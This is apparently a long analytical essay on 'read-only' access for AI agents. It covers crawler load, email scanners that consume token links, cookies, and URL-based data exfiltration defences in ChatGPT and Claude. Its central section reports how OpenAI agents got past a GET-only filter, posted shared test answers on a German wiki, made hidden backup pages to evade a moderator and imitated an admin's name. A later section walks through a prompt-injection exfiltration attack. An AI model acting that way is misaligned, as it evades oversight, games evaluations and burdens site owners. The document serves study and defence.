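According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), agents that the Foundation believes OpenAI operated made millions of automated data requests and visited millions of pages. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches the Wikidata database to answer each one. The Foundation wrote that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May.

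Some press coverage made this cautious claim sound stronger. NDTV's *Wikipedia Operator Says OpenAI's Rogue Agents Possibly Tied To Data Service Disruption*, a syndicated report, reports Wikimedia as saying that the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption. OpenAI told reporters that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* says that OpenAI hadn't independently verified any link to the outage. If the link is real, the agents' queries helped stop other people from using a public service.

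### Are these effects too small to count?

There is a good case for ignoring effects like these. Sites publish pages for people to read, and every reader adds to a log, so a rule against adding log lines would forbid reading. The scans of the UN site came to about one every six minutes, which should be a negligible load for a working web server, and the Department of Education reported no trouble even from 200,000 requests in a day. OpenAI's decision to treat excessive queries as lower-risk looks reasonable compared with incidents in which agents broke into other people's systems.

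The argument works well for a single request. It fails for large numbers of requests, partly because server load doesn't behave like a counter. Each fetch adds one to a counter, so the total effect is the sum. A server can handle more requests with no visible harm until it reaches its limit. Let K be the number of requests a server can handle each second, h the number that people send and a the number that agents send. Nobody notices the agents while h + a stays below K, but they reduce the room for a sudden rise in human requests from K − h to K − h − a. On most days this doesn't affect readers, but a larger rise, such as after a former president's death, makes them wait. So if a site reports no impact from a flood of requests, this shows only that it had capacity to spare at the time, not that the requests were harmless in general.

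Human visitors can also knock a small site offline when a popular one links to it, and nobody accuses them of writing to it. The comparison is fair as far as blame is concerned, but those visitors are the people the site exists to serve, and some of them may return or donate. Wikimedia similarly distinguishes older search crawlers, which slowed down when a server struggled and brought readers back, from newer bots, which do neither. PatronView's owner found that Anthropic's crawlers read 35,000 pages for every visitor they referred to him, compared with about 3,000 in Cloudflare's general figures. An agent that looks something up for a person at least serves one reader, even if that person never visits the site, but the 200,000 requests for a test question apparently served no readers.

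Even a single fetch leaves an entry in a third party's log, and the agent's user normally can't remove it. Nolan describes a case at Vanderbilt University, which publishes its visit statistics. Agents requested a single news address there tens of thousands of times, and their requests left queries about FBI crime data, along with one person's access key, in a log that anyone could read. The number of requests spoiled the university's statistics, but one request would have been enough to expose the key.

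Such records are useful. Rowan H-J could count the UN scans only because a scanner had kept records of them, and Cable and colleagues could count the requests to the Department of Education only because an archive had kept those.

It seems right to ignore the log line and the single counter increment when judging one request, but wrong to conclude that reading is harmless in any quantity. An agent sees only its own requests. The company that runs 400 agents can add up all their requests and have the agents share one copy of a page, so the company should set the limit. On the flood page, a limit of two fetches per agent would have allowed all 800, while a limit of ten fetches a day for the whole company would have left the counter at 60.

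## Email scanners that open unsubscribe links

Harm to visit counts and servers comes from large numbers of fetches, but a single fetch of some links in an ordinary mailbox can also do harm. These links act when opened, meaning that one GET request takes the recipient off a mailing list, confirms their email address, accepts an invitation for them or logs them in.

Unsubscribe links work without a login because the address contains a token, a long random string that the site created for one person and one purpose. In *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, Tennison uses the term "capability URL" for an address that gives access to anyone who has it. One of her examples is a Dropbox password reset link, which lets anyone who opens it before it expires change the account's password. Google's accelerator could delete pages in 2005 because it sent the user's login cookie. An address with a token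 needs no cookie, so a program with no access to the user's browser can trigger the action.

Tennison advises developers, in line with the HTTP standard, to use the token to grant access rather than to carry out an action. But she notes that a link in an email can only send a GET request. Hoffman-Andrews (2014), a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, commented on her guidance that "confirm email" and "unsubscribe" links typically break this rule because sites want to make the action easy. A site can follow the rule by having the link open a page with a button, but the user then has to click a second time.

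### The unsubscribe standard of 2017

Mail security software opens links to check whether they lead to malicious pages. Microsoft says its Safe Links service scans links before it delivers a message and "detonates" those without an established reputation, meaning it opens them in an isolated environment to see what happens.

Since 1998, email senders have been able to put an unsubscribe address in a List-Unsubscribe header, according to Palisade's *One-click unsubscribe and the RFC 8058 header pair*. Headers are labelled lines that accompany an email and that mail programs usually hide. The mail program can use the address to show its own unsubscribe button. But Levine and Herkula (2017) explain in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* that anti-spam software often fetched every address in the headers, and senders had no mechanical way to tell these requests from a subscriber's.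 As a result, people were unsubscribed without asking to be, though Levine and Herkula don't estimate how many.

Senders responded by making unsubscribe links open a page with a confirmation step that only a person would complete. CSA's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), from an association of email senders, points out that this broke the unsubscribe buttons in mail programs. This mattered to senders because people who find it hard to unsubscribe report the mail as junk, and a sender with many junk reports has trouble reaching anyone's inbox. A confirmation step also doesn't work when nobody is there to complete it, for instance when a mail system unsubscribes an abandoned mailbox.

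Levine and Herkula's standard, RFC 8058, uses the request method to separate the two kinds of visit:

1. The sender puts two headers in the message. List-Unsubscribe contains an address with enough information to identify the recipient and the list, preferably with a part that is hard to forge. List-Unsubscribe-Post contains the fixed text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click".
2. The sender signs both headers with DKIM, a digital signature that lets the receiving system check which domain signed the message and whether anyone has altered the signed parts.
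3. The user agrees to unsubscribe, usually by pressing a button in the mail program. The standard forbids the next step without the user's consent but leaves open how to obtain it.
4. The mail system sends a POST to the address, with the fixed text as the body and no cookies.
5. The sender's server checks the address and removes the recipient from the list without asking anything further.

A scanner that opens an unsubscribe link sends a GET request, and the server can respond with a confirmation page without changing the subscription. To unsubscribe someone, the scanner would have to send a POST request containing exactly the right text, which it has no reason to do just to load the page. The text is fixed for a different reason, which is to prevent a malicious email from making the mail system submit an arbitrary form on someone else's site.

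The remedy still depends on the sender. RFC 8058 doesn't change what a GET to the unsubscribe address does, so a sender can add both headers and still unsubscribe people whenever a scanner opens the link. Suped, an email services vendor, still advises senders dealing with unwanted unsubscribes caused by Microsoft's scanner to make sure that a GET changes nothing. The standard covers only unsubscribing, so it doesn't help with links that confirm an address, accept an invitation or log someone in.

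### Spent sign-in links and automatic approvals

Some sites let people log in by opening a link that works once. Supabase, which supplies login systems to developers, warns in *Email Templates* that a scanner can use up the link as soon as the email arrives. The user then clicks it and gets the error "Token has expired or is invalid". In *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, a developer reported the same problem and said many of the requests came from Microsoft's network addresses. Users who asked for a few more links got their accounts blocked.

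Even a HEAD request, which asks only for a page's headers, can use up a token. *Dealing with HEAD requests* describes how Hotmail's link check used up tokens because the site's program ran the same steps for HEAD as for GET. Running those steps only for GET fixed the problem, but it wouldn't help against a scanner that fetches the whole page.

A scanner that uses up a sign-in link does less harm than one whose request changes something, because the user can ask for another link. Auth0's *Brute-Force Unblock Link in Emails Consumed by Security Scanners* describes a link that lifts the block placed on an account after repeated failed logins to protect against password guessing. A scanner opened the link and unblocked the account without anyone deciding to, and the owner got an error message. Trusona, a login vendor, warns of a related fraud in which someone registers with another person's email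 address and that person's scanner confirms the registration.

Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*, described a company that emailed its staff links for approving or rejecting requests. Kwitny reported that requests were approved the moment the email arrived. The "Approve" link came first, and when Kwitny swapped it with the "Reject" link, the requests were rejected instead. This suggests that something was opening the first link regardless of what the link did. Three days later, Kwitny wrote that a log of network addresses proved it was Microsoft's Defender.

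Another user, ExMSW4319, objected that the process had no authorisation, since anyone who could guess a link could click it. Kwitny replied that each link contained a random key that nobody could guess. That keeps strangers out, but the scanner didn't have to guess the key, because the company had put it in the email. Kwitny eventually worked around the problem by exempting that one sender from the phishing checks, but admitted that an outsider could now get past the checks by faking the sender's address.

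### Five links in one message

An agent that reads someone's mail also has all the tokens in it. Suppose a user asks an agent when the next volunteers' meeting at a community garden starts. The latest message from the garden doesn't give the time, but it has five links, and opening two of them triggers an action.

| Link text | Address | What a GET does | What the agent can tell beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
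| Agenda for 12 June | garden.example/meetings/12-june | Shows the agenda | Almost certainly a page to read |
| How to find us | garden.example/map | Shows a map | Almost certainly a page to read |
| I'll be there | garden.example/reply?meeting=41&answer=yes&key=9tR4vQ | Tells the organisers that the user is coming | Text and address both point to an action |
| See your shifts | garden.example/s/m2Xp7K | Shows the user's shifts and accepts them | The text suggests a page to read, but the address seems to contain a token |
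| Unsubscribe | garden.example/u/c8Lw3Z | Shows a page with a confirmation button | The text points to an action, but there may be a button first |

If the agent goes by the link text alone, it avoids "I'll be there" and "Unsubscribe" but opens "See your shifts", which leads the garden's organizers to expect the user to come and work. The agent is not to blame, as with a delete link labelled "View details", but judged by its effect, the request wasn't a read. A GET-only rule allows the agent to open all five links.

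The agent can judge these links better by their addresses. The agenda and the map have addresses that could be the same in every volunteer's copy of the message. If the agent fetches them without cookies, the requests normally don't identify whose reply or subscription to change. The other three addresses seem to contain tokens, so an agent that avoids tokens skips both dangerous links, as well as an unsubscribe page that would have been harmless. It opens the agenda and finds the time there, so it doesn't need the other links.

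The addresses in real newsletters are often less informative. Supabase mentions that some email providers overwrite the links in a message to track clicks. All five addresses might then look like "click.example/c/" followed by random characters, and the agent would again have to rely on the link text. If it has access to the message's headers, it can check whether one of the addresses also appears under List-Unsubscribe, but there is no equivalent header for links that accept shifts.

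### What SameSite cookies leave open

An agent using a logged-in browser can also act in the user's name by opening a link that has no token, because the user's cookies can authorize the request.

Browsers' main defence is a cookie attribute called SameSite, which a site can set to limit when the browser sends each cookie. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), a revised cookie standard, sets out the rules. The IETF's steering group approved an earlier draft in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025). The table gives the usual result for each of the attribute's three values.

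| How the request starts | Strict | Lax | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another site's page loads an image from the site | Withheld | Withheld | Sent, unless the browser blocks third-party cookies |
| A form on another site sends a POST and opens the result | Withheld | Withheld | Sent |
| The user clicks a link on another site | Withheld | Sent | Sent |
| The user types the address into the browser | Sent | Sent | Sent |

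Under Lax, the browser sends the cookie with a request from another site's page only if the request changes the page in the address bar and uses a safe method. That stops the hidden purchase form from the first section, though some browsers make a temporary exception for very new cookies that have no SameSite setting. Lax doesn't stop requests from ordinary links, so it relies on developers to keep GET harmless. Bingler and colleagues don't regard Lax as a robust defence against forged requests in general.

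Strict cookies close this gap but annoy people. Bingler and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks a link in webmail to a secret project's site. The site doesn't recognise the user and returns a "page not found" error.

The last row of the table matters for agents because the software that drives the browser may copy the address out of the message and tell the browser to go there, instead of clicking the link in the webmail page. The standard treats a request that no page started as coming from the same site, so the browser would send even Strict cookies. Depending on how the developers connected the agent to the browser, the agent could therefore have less protection than a person who clicks the same link.

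Bingler and colleagues suggest that sites use one cookie for reading, set to Lax or None, and another for writing, set to Strict. A user who arrives from an email can then view the project but has to log in again before changing it. This could also work well for agents, because a user could give an agent only the reading cookie and the site itself would refuse any changes. But every site would have to build this separately and classify its own actions correctly.

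### Confirmation pages, cookies and asking

A confirmation page is the best remedy because it makes opening the link a read-only action again. Some developers have weakened it to save their users a click. In *Do mail servers follow links in emails*, a developer called Chris wrote in 2019 that he had kept sign-in links working despite a client's scanner by using a form that submitted itself as soon as the page loaded. Two years later, another commenter reported that Microsoft seemed to be running a scanner that submitted such forms automatically. A button that someone has to press should work better against scanners, and Supabase also suggests a code that the user types in. Neither will stop an AI agent, which can press a button or type a code, but an agent that presses "Confirm" is doing more than reading.

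Confirmation pages are a limited solution because only the site can add them. Stytch, another login vendor, instead tries to detect scanners so that they don't use up the token. Detection helps little with an agent in the user's own browser, because its requests look much like the user's.

An agent's developer can make it fetch pages without cookies, without needing anyone else's cooperation. The agent then can't act through the user's logged-in accounts, but it also can't read pages behind a login. Links that contain a token still work without cookies. One-click unsubscribe requests, for example, work even though the standard forbids sending cookies with them.

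Asking the user works for "I'll be there", because the user knows whether they are coming. It works badly for "See your shifts", because neither the user nor the agent knows that opening the page accepts the shifts. To catch that link, the agent would have to ask about every address with a token, and a user who gets forty such questions a day will probably stop reading them.

A sensible default for an agent that only needs to look something up is to read the message first, then fetch links that contain no tokens, without sending cookies. It would leave links with tokens closed unless the user has asked for what they appear to do. The agent will sometimes fail to find an answer, mostly in newsletters that track every link, and the user can then decide whether to open the link.

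## The German programming wiki that OpenAI agents edited with GET requests

Mail scanners sometimes trigger unsubscribe links by accident when they send GET requests. In May and June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI deliberately used GET requests to write on other people's websites. Most of this writing was on DseWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki), a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI had apparently relied on a GET-only rule to prevent such edits, so the case directly tests that rule.

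### From a practice page to 13,000 edits in a week

Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed the events from the wiki's edit history. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline based on their report. Simon Willison also argued in 2005 that the HTTP standard left room for exceptions.

The agents seem to have been taking a timed test of how well they could find facts on the web. According to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report from the German news agency dpa-AFX, the test had several rounds, and the agents had much less time to answer after the first. Some also got questions that other agents had already answered, so an agent could save another a lot of searching by leaving its answers somewhere public.

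On 11 May, agents posted "test link" edits on the practice page of UseModWiki, a site named after the old wiki software that DseWiki appears to run on. On 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up.

The surge came on 16 June. Over the following week the agents made about 13,000 edits, or roughly one every 45 seconds, day and night. By 19 June they had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", and one agent posted a notice telling the others where to find them.

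On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began to browse the wiki the way people do. The edits stopped the next day. One more burst of edits, on a different topic, came on 1 and 2 July, and nobody has publicly explained it.

The four researchers found all this in late August. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The researchers wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the public web, so they asked Kimi K3, another company's language model, what kinds of software might accept changes by GET. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it listed UseModWiki second under that heading.

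They published their report on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter covered it for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't read, but acknowledged the "wiki incident" in a post on X a day later.

### What researchers counted and what OpenAI confirmed

News reports give different but mostly consistent totals for the agents' edits. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 for DseWiki and roughly 18,000 for all the sites in the researchers' report, including PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. The dpa-AFX report attributes all 18,000 to DseWiki, which looks like a mix-up of the two figures. The agents posted under more than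 3,700 names.

OpenAI has confirmed much less than the researchers describe. Its post confirmed that the activity came from its agents but didn't go into the details, as dpa-AFX noted. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the company didn't explain what it knew or when it learned of the edits.

This short confirmation is valuable because the other evidence of who ran the agents is circumstantial. About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", referred to OpenAI, but anyone can pick a name like that. About 98.5% of the edits came from Azure addresses, which Microsoft also rents to many other customers.

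OpenAI hasn't published the agents' instructions or network settings, so the rest is inference. The researchers think the agents were probably allowed to search the web for answers but not to post anything. Willison infers the GET-only filter from a message in which one agent advised others about blocked POST requests. He concludes that the agents' traffic went through an OpenAI program that allowed only GET requests, except to a few approved destinations. The message is good evidence that something blocked the POST requests, because an agent had little reason to make that up, but it doesn't show every rule the filter applied.

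The researchers also infer that OpenAI employees found the wiki and shut the agents down. The timing makes this likely. If they are right, someone at OpenAI knew about the edits almost eleven weeks before the company acknowledged them.

### How a GET request could save a page

When a person edits a wiki page, the browser normally submits the edit form by POST. A program on the server then reads the values it needs, such as the page name and the new text. But a request can also carry values in its address, as a GET search does.

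UseModWiki uses a module called CGI.pm, which puts values from web addresses and submitted forms into a single collection. Looking up a value doesn't show which source it came from, so the wiki's program treats a fetched address that contains the right values like a submitted form and saves the page.

This design was common when UseModWiki 1.0 appeared in September 2003. Willison notes that the programming language PHP has a similar feature, and that Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, originally had one too, possibly at his suggestion. Django's developers removed it in 2008 and removed its replacement in 2015.

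Google's accelerator could delete pages on Backpack just by following links, but no link on DseWiki would save an agent's message. The agent had to put the message into an address itself and then fetch that address. This happened 17,000 times, so it seems unlikely to have been accidental.

It remains unclear how so many agents ended up on the same neglected wiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice, so that later agents already knew where to look, and he would like OpenAI to confirm or deny this. A simpler explanation may account for part of it. The agents were probably copies of the same model or closely related models, and copies that face the same obstacle are likely to think of the same workaround. Kimi K3 named UseModWiki almost at once, and the agents' first known test edits were on UseModWiki's own site.

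### What the edits do to each definition of a read

The filter worked as designed. It classified requests by HTTP method, so it counted all of the GET edits as reads, just like a fetch of the wiki's front page.

Judged by their effect, the GET requests that edited the wiki were writes, even if the protected state P includes only the text of the wiki's pages. Without the agents, DseWiki would have had about 0.2 edits in the 39 days from 24 May to 2 July, based on its rate of 20 edits in ten years, so practically every change in that period came from the agents.

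The edits are also not read only under the intent-based definition, which requires that the sender not ask for a change. An agent that leaves a message for another agent wants the page to change. Willison thinks the agents clearly knew about the flaw in UseModWiki and searched for sites that had it.

Under the definition by information sent out, access is read only if the server receives nothing that the user would want to keep private. There was apparently no ordinary user here, but OpenAI presumably did not want answers to its test questions on a public wiki. Nobody had labeled DseWiki as read only, and wikis are meant to be edited. If OpenAI's engineers thought of the agents' web access as "read only", that label was wrong.

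A defender of GET-only rules could reply that DseWiki is a relic and that most sites today accept changes only by POST. That is a good argument for an agent that isn't looking for a way to write. Suppose one site in 10,000 lets a visitor save text by GET. An agent that visits a site for some other reason has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on such a site, and it would still have to send the right values. But an agent that wants to write can keep trying. If q is the share of sites with the flaw and a group of agents tries n sites at random, the chance that they find at least one is

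1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 1/10,000 and n = 50,000, that is about 99.3%. The OpenAI agents probably needed far fewer attempts, because they could search for the right software by name. A GET-only rule therefore protects reasonably well against accidental writes but very little against an agent that has a reason to write.

### Public data that the rule blocked

The same rule also blocked some of the reading the agents were supposed to do. In the message that Willison quotes, the agent was trying to get data from a server running Power BI, Microsoft's service for publishing interactive charts. Loading the figures behind a chart required a POST, which the filter blocked. Like the catalogue searches that a GET-only rule blocks, the request was for information and presumably changed nothing except a log.

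| Request | Method | Changes the site's content? | What the GET-only rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an article | GET | No | Allows it, correctly |
| Save a message on DseWiki | GET | Yes | Allows it, wrongly |
| Load figures from the Power BI server | POST | Presumably not | Blocks it, wrongly |
| Post a comment through a form | POST | Yes | Blocks it, correctly |

The two errors may be connected. An agent that can't load public data normally has a reason to look for another way, and the message about the Power BI server described a way around the filter. If the rule had let the agents read everything public, they would have had one less reason to test its limits. They would still have had the time limit, though, which seems to be the main reason they shared answers.

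### Hours of clean-up

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He told Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that the operator of DseWiki, a volunteer site, had spent hours cleaning up after the agents. The researchers found that the agents wrote new posts faster than the administrator could delete old ones. Some agents registered a user name almost identical to an administrator's and posted under it, according to dpa-AFX.

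The wiki's edit history kept the posts after they were deleted, and the researchers used it to rebuild the deleted pages. The small site's history now consists mostly of agents talking to each other. On 6 September, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways. Three days later, Leitner said the company hadn't contacted him.

### More wikis, and two link shorteners

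Within hours of the report, others began finding more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. His volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. They disagreed on the number, but all those that Reuters spoke to put it above ten.

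Many of the sites are obscure. Nolan reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. Others are wikis about games, a hobbyist site about text editing software and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, including some about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

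The evidence for the other sites is weaker than the evidence for DseWiki. Investigators mostly matched text, user names or unusual research questions from one site to another. Axios noted that most finds were a handful of posts, that much of the activity had no independent confirmation, and that investigators hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI had by then acknowledged only the German wiki. Rowan H-J, who counted the scans of the UN's statistics site, says OpenAI has confirmed several wikis, so it may have acknowledged more at another time.

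On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation added its own findings. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), an AI consultant's summary in German, reports that agents the foundation attributes to OpenAI edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool it hosts, and sent the millions of requests that strained its servers. Januschewsky stresses that the agents didn't manage to break in. He also points out that the foundation discovered the activity itself, not through OpenAI.

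Two link shorteners, services that turn a long web address into a short one, may be the most troublesome finds for a read-only rule. They belong to Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto, and most of the investigators count them among the sites where agents communicated. At Vanderbilt, the agents' queries ended up in a public log, though it isn't clear whether the agents meant to leave messages there. Either way, an agent can write to the public web just by requesting a page from a server that publishes its log. This method doesn't depend on a flaw like UseModWiki's, so replacing every old wiki wouldn't prevent it.

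### Old software, a naive filter or the agents?

The HTTP standard makes the site responsible for keeping GET requests read-only, and DseWiki's operator had left saving by GET enabled, probably without knowing it. The flaw did the wiki little harm for more than two decades because visitors could already make the same edits through the ordinary form. It became important because OpenAI's filter relied on other people's servers to follow the standard.

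Willison calls the assumption behind the filter "quite naïve", which seems fair. Twenty-one years earlier, Google's accelerator had run into sites that made changes in response to GET requests, and the four researchers got a list of vulnerable software by asking a language model. In OpenAI's defence, no filter stops everything, and its engineers may have expected the agents not to look for gaps.

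Larsen told Axios that he hadn't expected "such egregious misaligned behavior" so soon, and Von Arx thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted its agents to do this. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it told the agents, which is a reason for caution. If nobody had told them not to post or share answers, the first lists of links might have been a resourceful approach to a research task. The later backup copies are much harder to excuse, because an agent that makes them in response to a moderator deleting its pages has good evidence that the site's owner wants it to stop.

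Leitner objected to blaming the AI at all. He said it was doing what its makers had created it to do, and that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it". He seems right about who should answer for the damage. OpenAI chose the filter and set the time limit, and if Willison is right about the network, all of the agents' web traffic passed through a system OpenAI controlled, while the moderator could only delete pages. We can blame the company and still call the agents' behaviour bad, because the company also has to change how they behave.

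Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expects agents to create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). If he is right, a company can't assume that its agents won't use a loophole just because it takes some effort to find.

### Security incident or misalignment?

OpenAI classified the wiki edits as misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to do what people intended. It said on X that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. It had handled the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident because its models had compromised another company's systems, and it said it had disclosed the break-in the day after. Reuters gave the distinction some support by describing the activity on the further sites as short of hacking and in some ways closer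 to spam.

The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the German wiki's site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that these amounted to a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this.

The label affects who hears about an event. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't give the date. No US law required OpenAI to disclose what happened. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these.

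Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI kept the matter quiet. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known about the wiki for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. Gizmodo asked OpenAI whether it had known before Reuters asked, but had not received an answer when it published *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

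The same event can be both "misalignment", which explains why the agents acted as they did, and a "security incident", which describes what happened to somebody's system. Whatever an agent's reason for harming a stranger's website, the operator has the same pages to delete. It would make more sense to decide whom to notify based on who was affected. On that basis, OpenAI should have told DseWiki's operator in June, if its employees had found the wiki by then.

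OpenAI has moved some way towards this. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports of other cases. One case, described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, dates from October 2025, when a model was being tested on whether it could cite public data. When the model couldn't find the information it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. As in the wiki case, the model wrote to the public web to complete a task that only asked it to look something up. OpenAI has since switched off live internet access during training, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

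## Addresses that carry private data: link checks in ChatGPT and Claude

The agents on DseWiki put messages into web addresses, and the wiki's old software saved those messages as page text. But a server without such software still receives the address an agent requests, and usually records it in an access log. If an agent fetches an address that ends with the user's date of birth, whoever runs the site can read the date in the log, even if the page that comes back is blank and nothing else on the site changes.

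This fetch is a read by most definitions. It uses GET, it doesn't change the site's pages, and an agent tricked into it wasn't trying to change anything. The only definition that excludes it is the one based on what information the agent sends out. The user also can't easily get that information back. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some customers' data, but it warns that a website's publisher may still keep whatever was in the address.

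### How a page gets an agent to send data

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the danger with a made-up address, "attacker.example/collect?data=", followed by something private. The attack is a form of prompt injection and goes like this:

1. An attacker writes a page with instructions for AI models, telling them to fetch that address with, say, the user's email address or the title of a document at the end.
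2. An agent reads the page while it helps a user. It already has the private information, because it needed it for the task or found it in the user's files.
3. If the model follows the instructions, the agent puts the information into the address and sends the request.
4. The attacker reads the information in the server's log.

The user may not see this happen, because an agent can make the request in the background, for instance to load an image or preview a link. Keeping the private information out of the model's written answer doesn't protect it, because the request has already sent it.

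This has happened in real products. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes a flaw of this kind in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. A security blogger had reported a similar problem in ChatGPT in early 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft's Bing Chat had it too, and in May 2023 Microsoft stopped images from loading there in general. OpenAI added a first check on addresses in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025.

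### OpenAI's check against a public index

OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough of a defence. First, many respectable sites have redirects, which are addresses that immediately send the visitor on to another site, so a check that looks only at the first site can let an agent through to an attacker's server. Second, a strict list produces many false alarms because people visit far more than a few famous sites, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

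OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It runs a crawler that collects public addresses much as a search engine does, without access to anybody's conversations, accounts or personal data. Before an agent fetches an address automatically, OpenAI's software checks whether the crawler has recorded that same address. If so, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the software either has the agent try a different website or warns the user and waits for a decision.

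The crawler has no information about the user, so an address it found by itself is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. It might well have recorded "attacker.example/collect", but it is very unlikely to have recorded the same address with a particular user's email address at the end. An attacker can't get around this by adding more pages to the index, because they would have to already know or guess the secret to add the right address.

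Addresses that users type themselves are an exception. As Embrace The Red understands it, ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of the chat. This is reasonable, since a user who pastes an address has usually chosen to visit it.

OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, it applies to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, the company's browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, as well as to links in a chat. When Safe Url detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it either shows the user that information and lets them refuse to send it, or blocks the request.

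Asking the user works well if the address ends in "data=" followed by a readable email address. It works less well if the information is encoded as random-looking characters, because many legitimate addresses look like that too. OpenAI's worry about users who click through warnings also applies here, so the check depends on warnings being rare.

OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. It says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop a page from deceiving the user or giving the agent harmful instructions. An indexed page's address will pass the check even if the page contains a false claim, and the agent may repeat that claim.

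The check also protects only the products that use it. Embrace The Red notes that ChatGPT's apps for Macs and iPhones lacked the earlier version, and says there's a continuing risk that some of OpenAI's developers don't know about the check. The German wiki provides some evidence of this risk. OpenAI published its explanation in January 2026, and four months later its agents were composing addresses that contained whole messages. The crawler couldn't have recorded those addresses beforehand, so the check presumably didn't apply to these agents, which seem to have been in a test with no ordinary users to protect.

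### Anthropic's rule for Claude

Anthropic's fetch tool follows a different rule, which needs no index of the web. Claude can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation. The address can come from the user's messages, earlier searches and fetches, or the results of client-side tools, which are programs that the developer runs, such as one that retrieves the user's mail. Claude can't fetch an address that it composed itself, even if it writes a program that prints the address, because the output of code that runs on Anthropic's machines doesn't count as a source. If Claude tries, the tool returns an error.

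Under this rule, someone other than Claude must have written the address. An attacker can email the user an address, but the attacker has to write it before learning the user's secret, so the address can't contain the secret.

Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, agrees that the ban on composed addresses stops the most common attacks, but notes that an application's "user messages" often contain text the user didn't write. For example, a program that sorts customers' complaints may paste each one into its message to Claude, and every address in the complaint then counts as coming from the user. Client-side tools have the same weakness. Anthropic has since added a setting that excludes addresses found only in the results of those tools, which is useful for developers whose mail programs pass on strangers' messages.

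Links inside fetched pages were a bigger problem. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Ayush Paul used them to get a user's name, home city and employer out of the Claude app, and that Anthropic then stopped the app's tool from opening links found in fetched pages. In August, Anthropic's developer documentation still listed earlier fetches as a permitted source of links and warned of a remaining risk.

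Developers who want more protection can give the tool a list of allowed domains. Anthropic lets them permit a whole site, including its subdomains, or only part of one, such as "example.com/blog". They can instead list domains to block, though that helps little against an attacker who can register a new domain. Either list can fail if two names look alike. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, so a developer who checks a list by eye could approve a fake "amazon.com" spelled with the Cyrillic letter.

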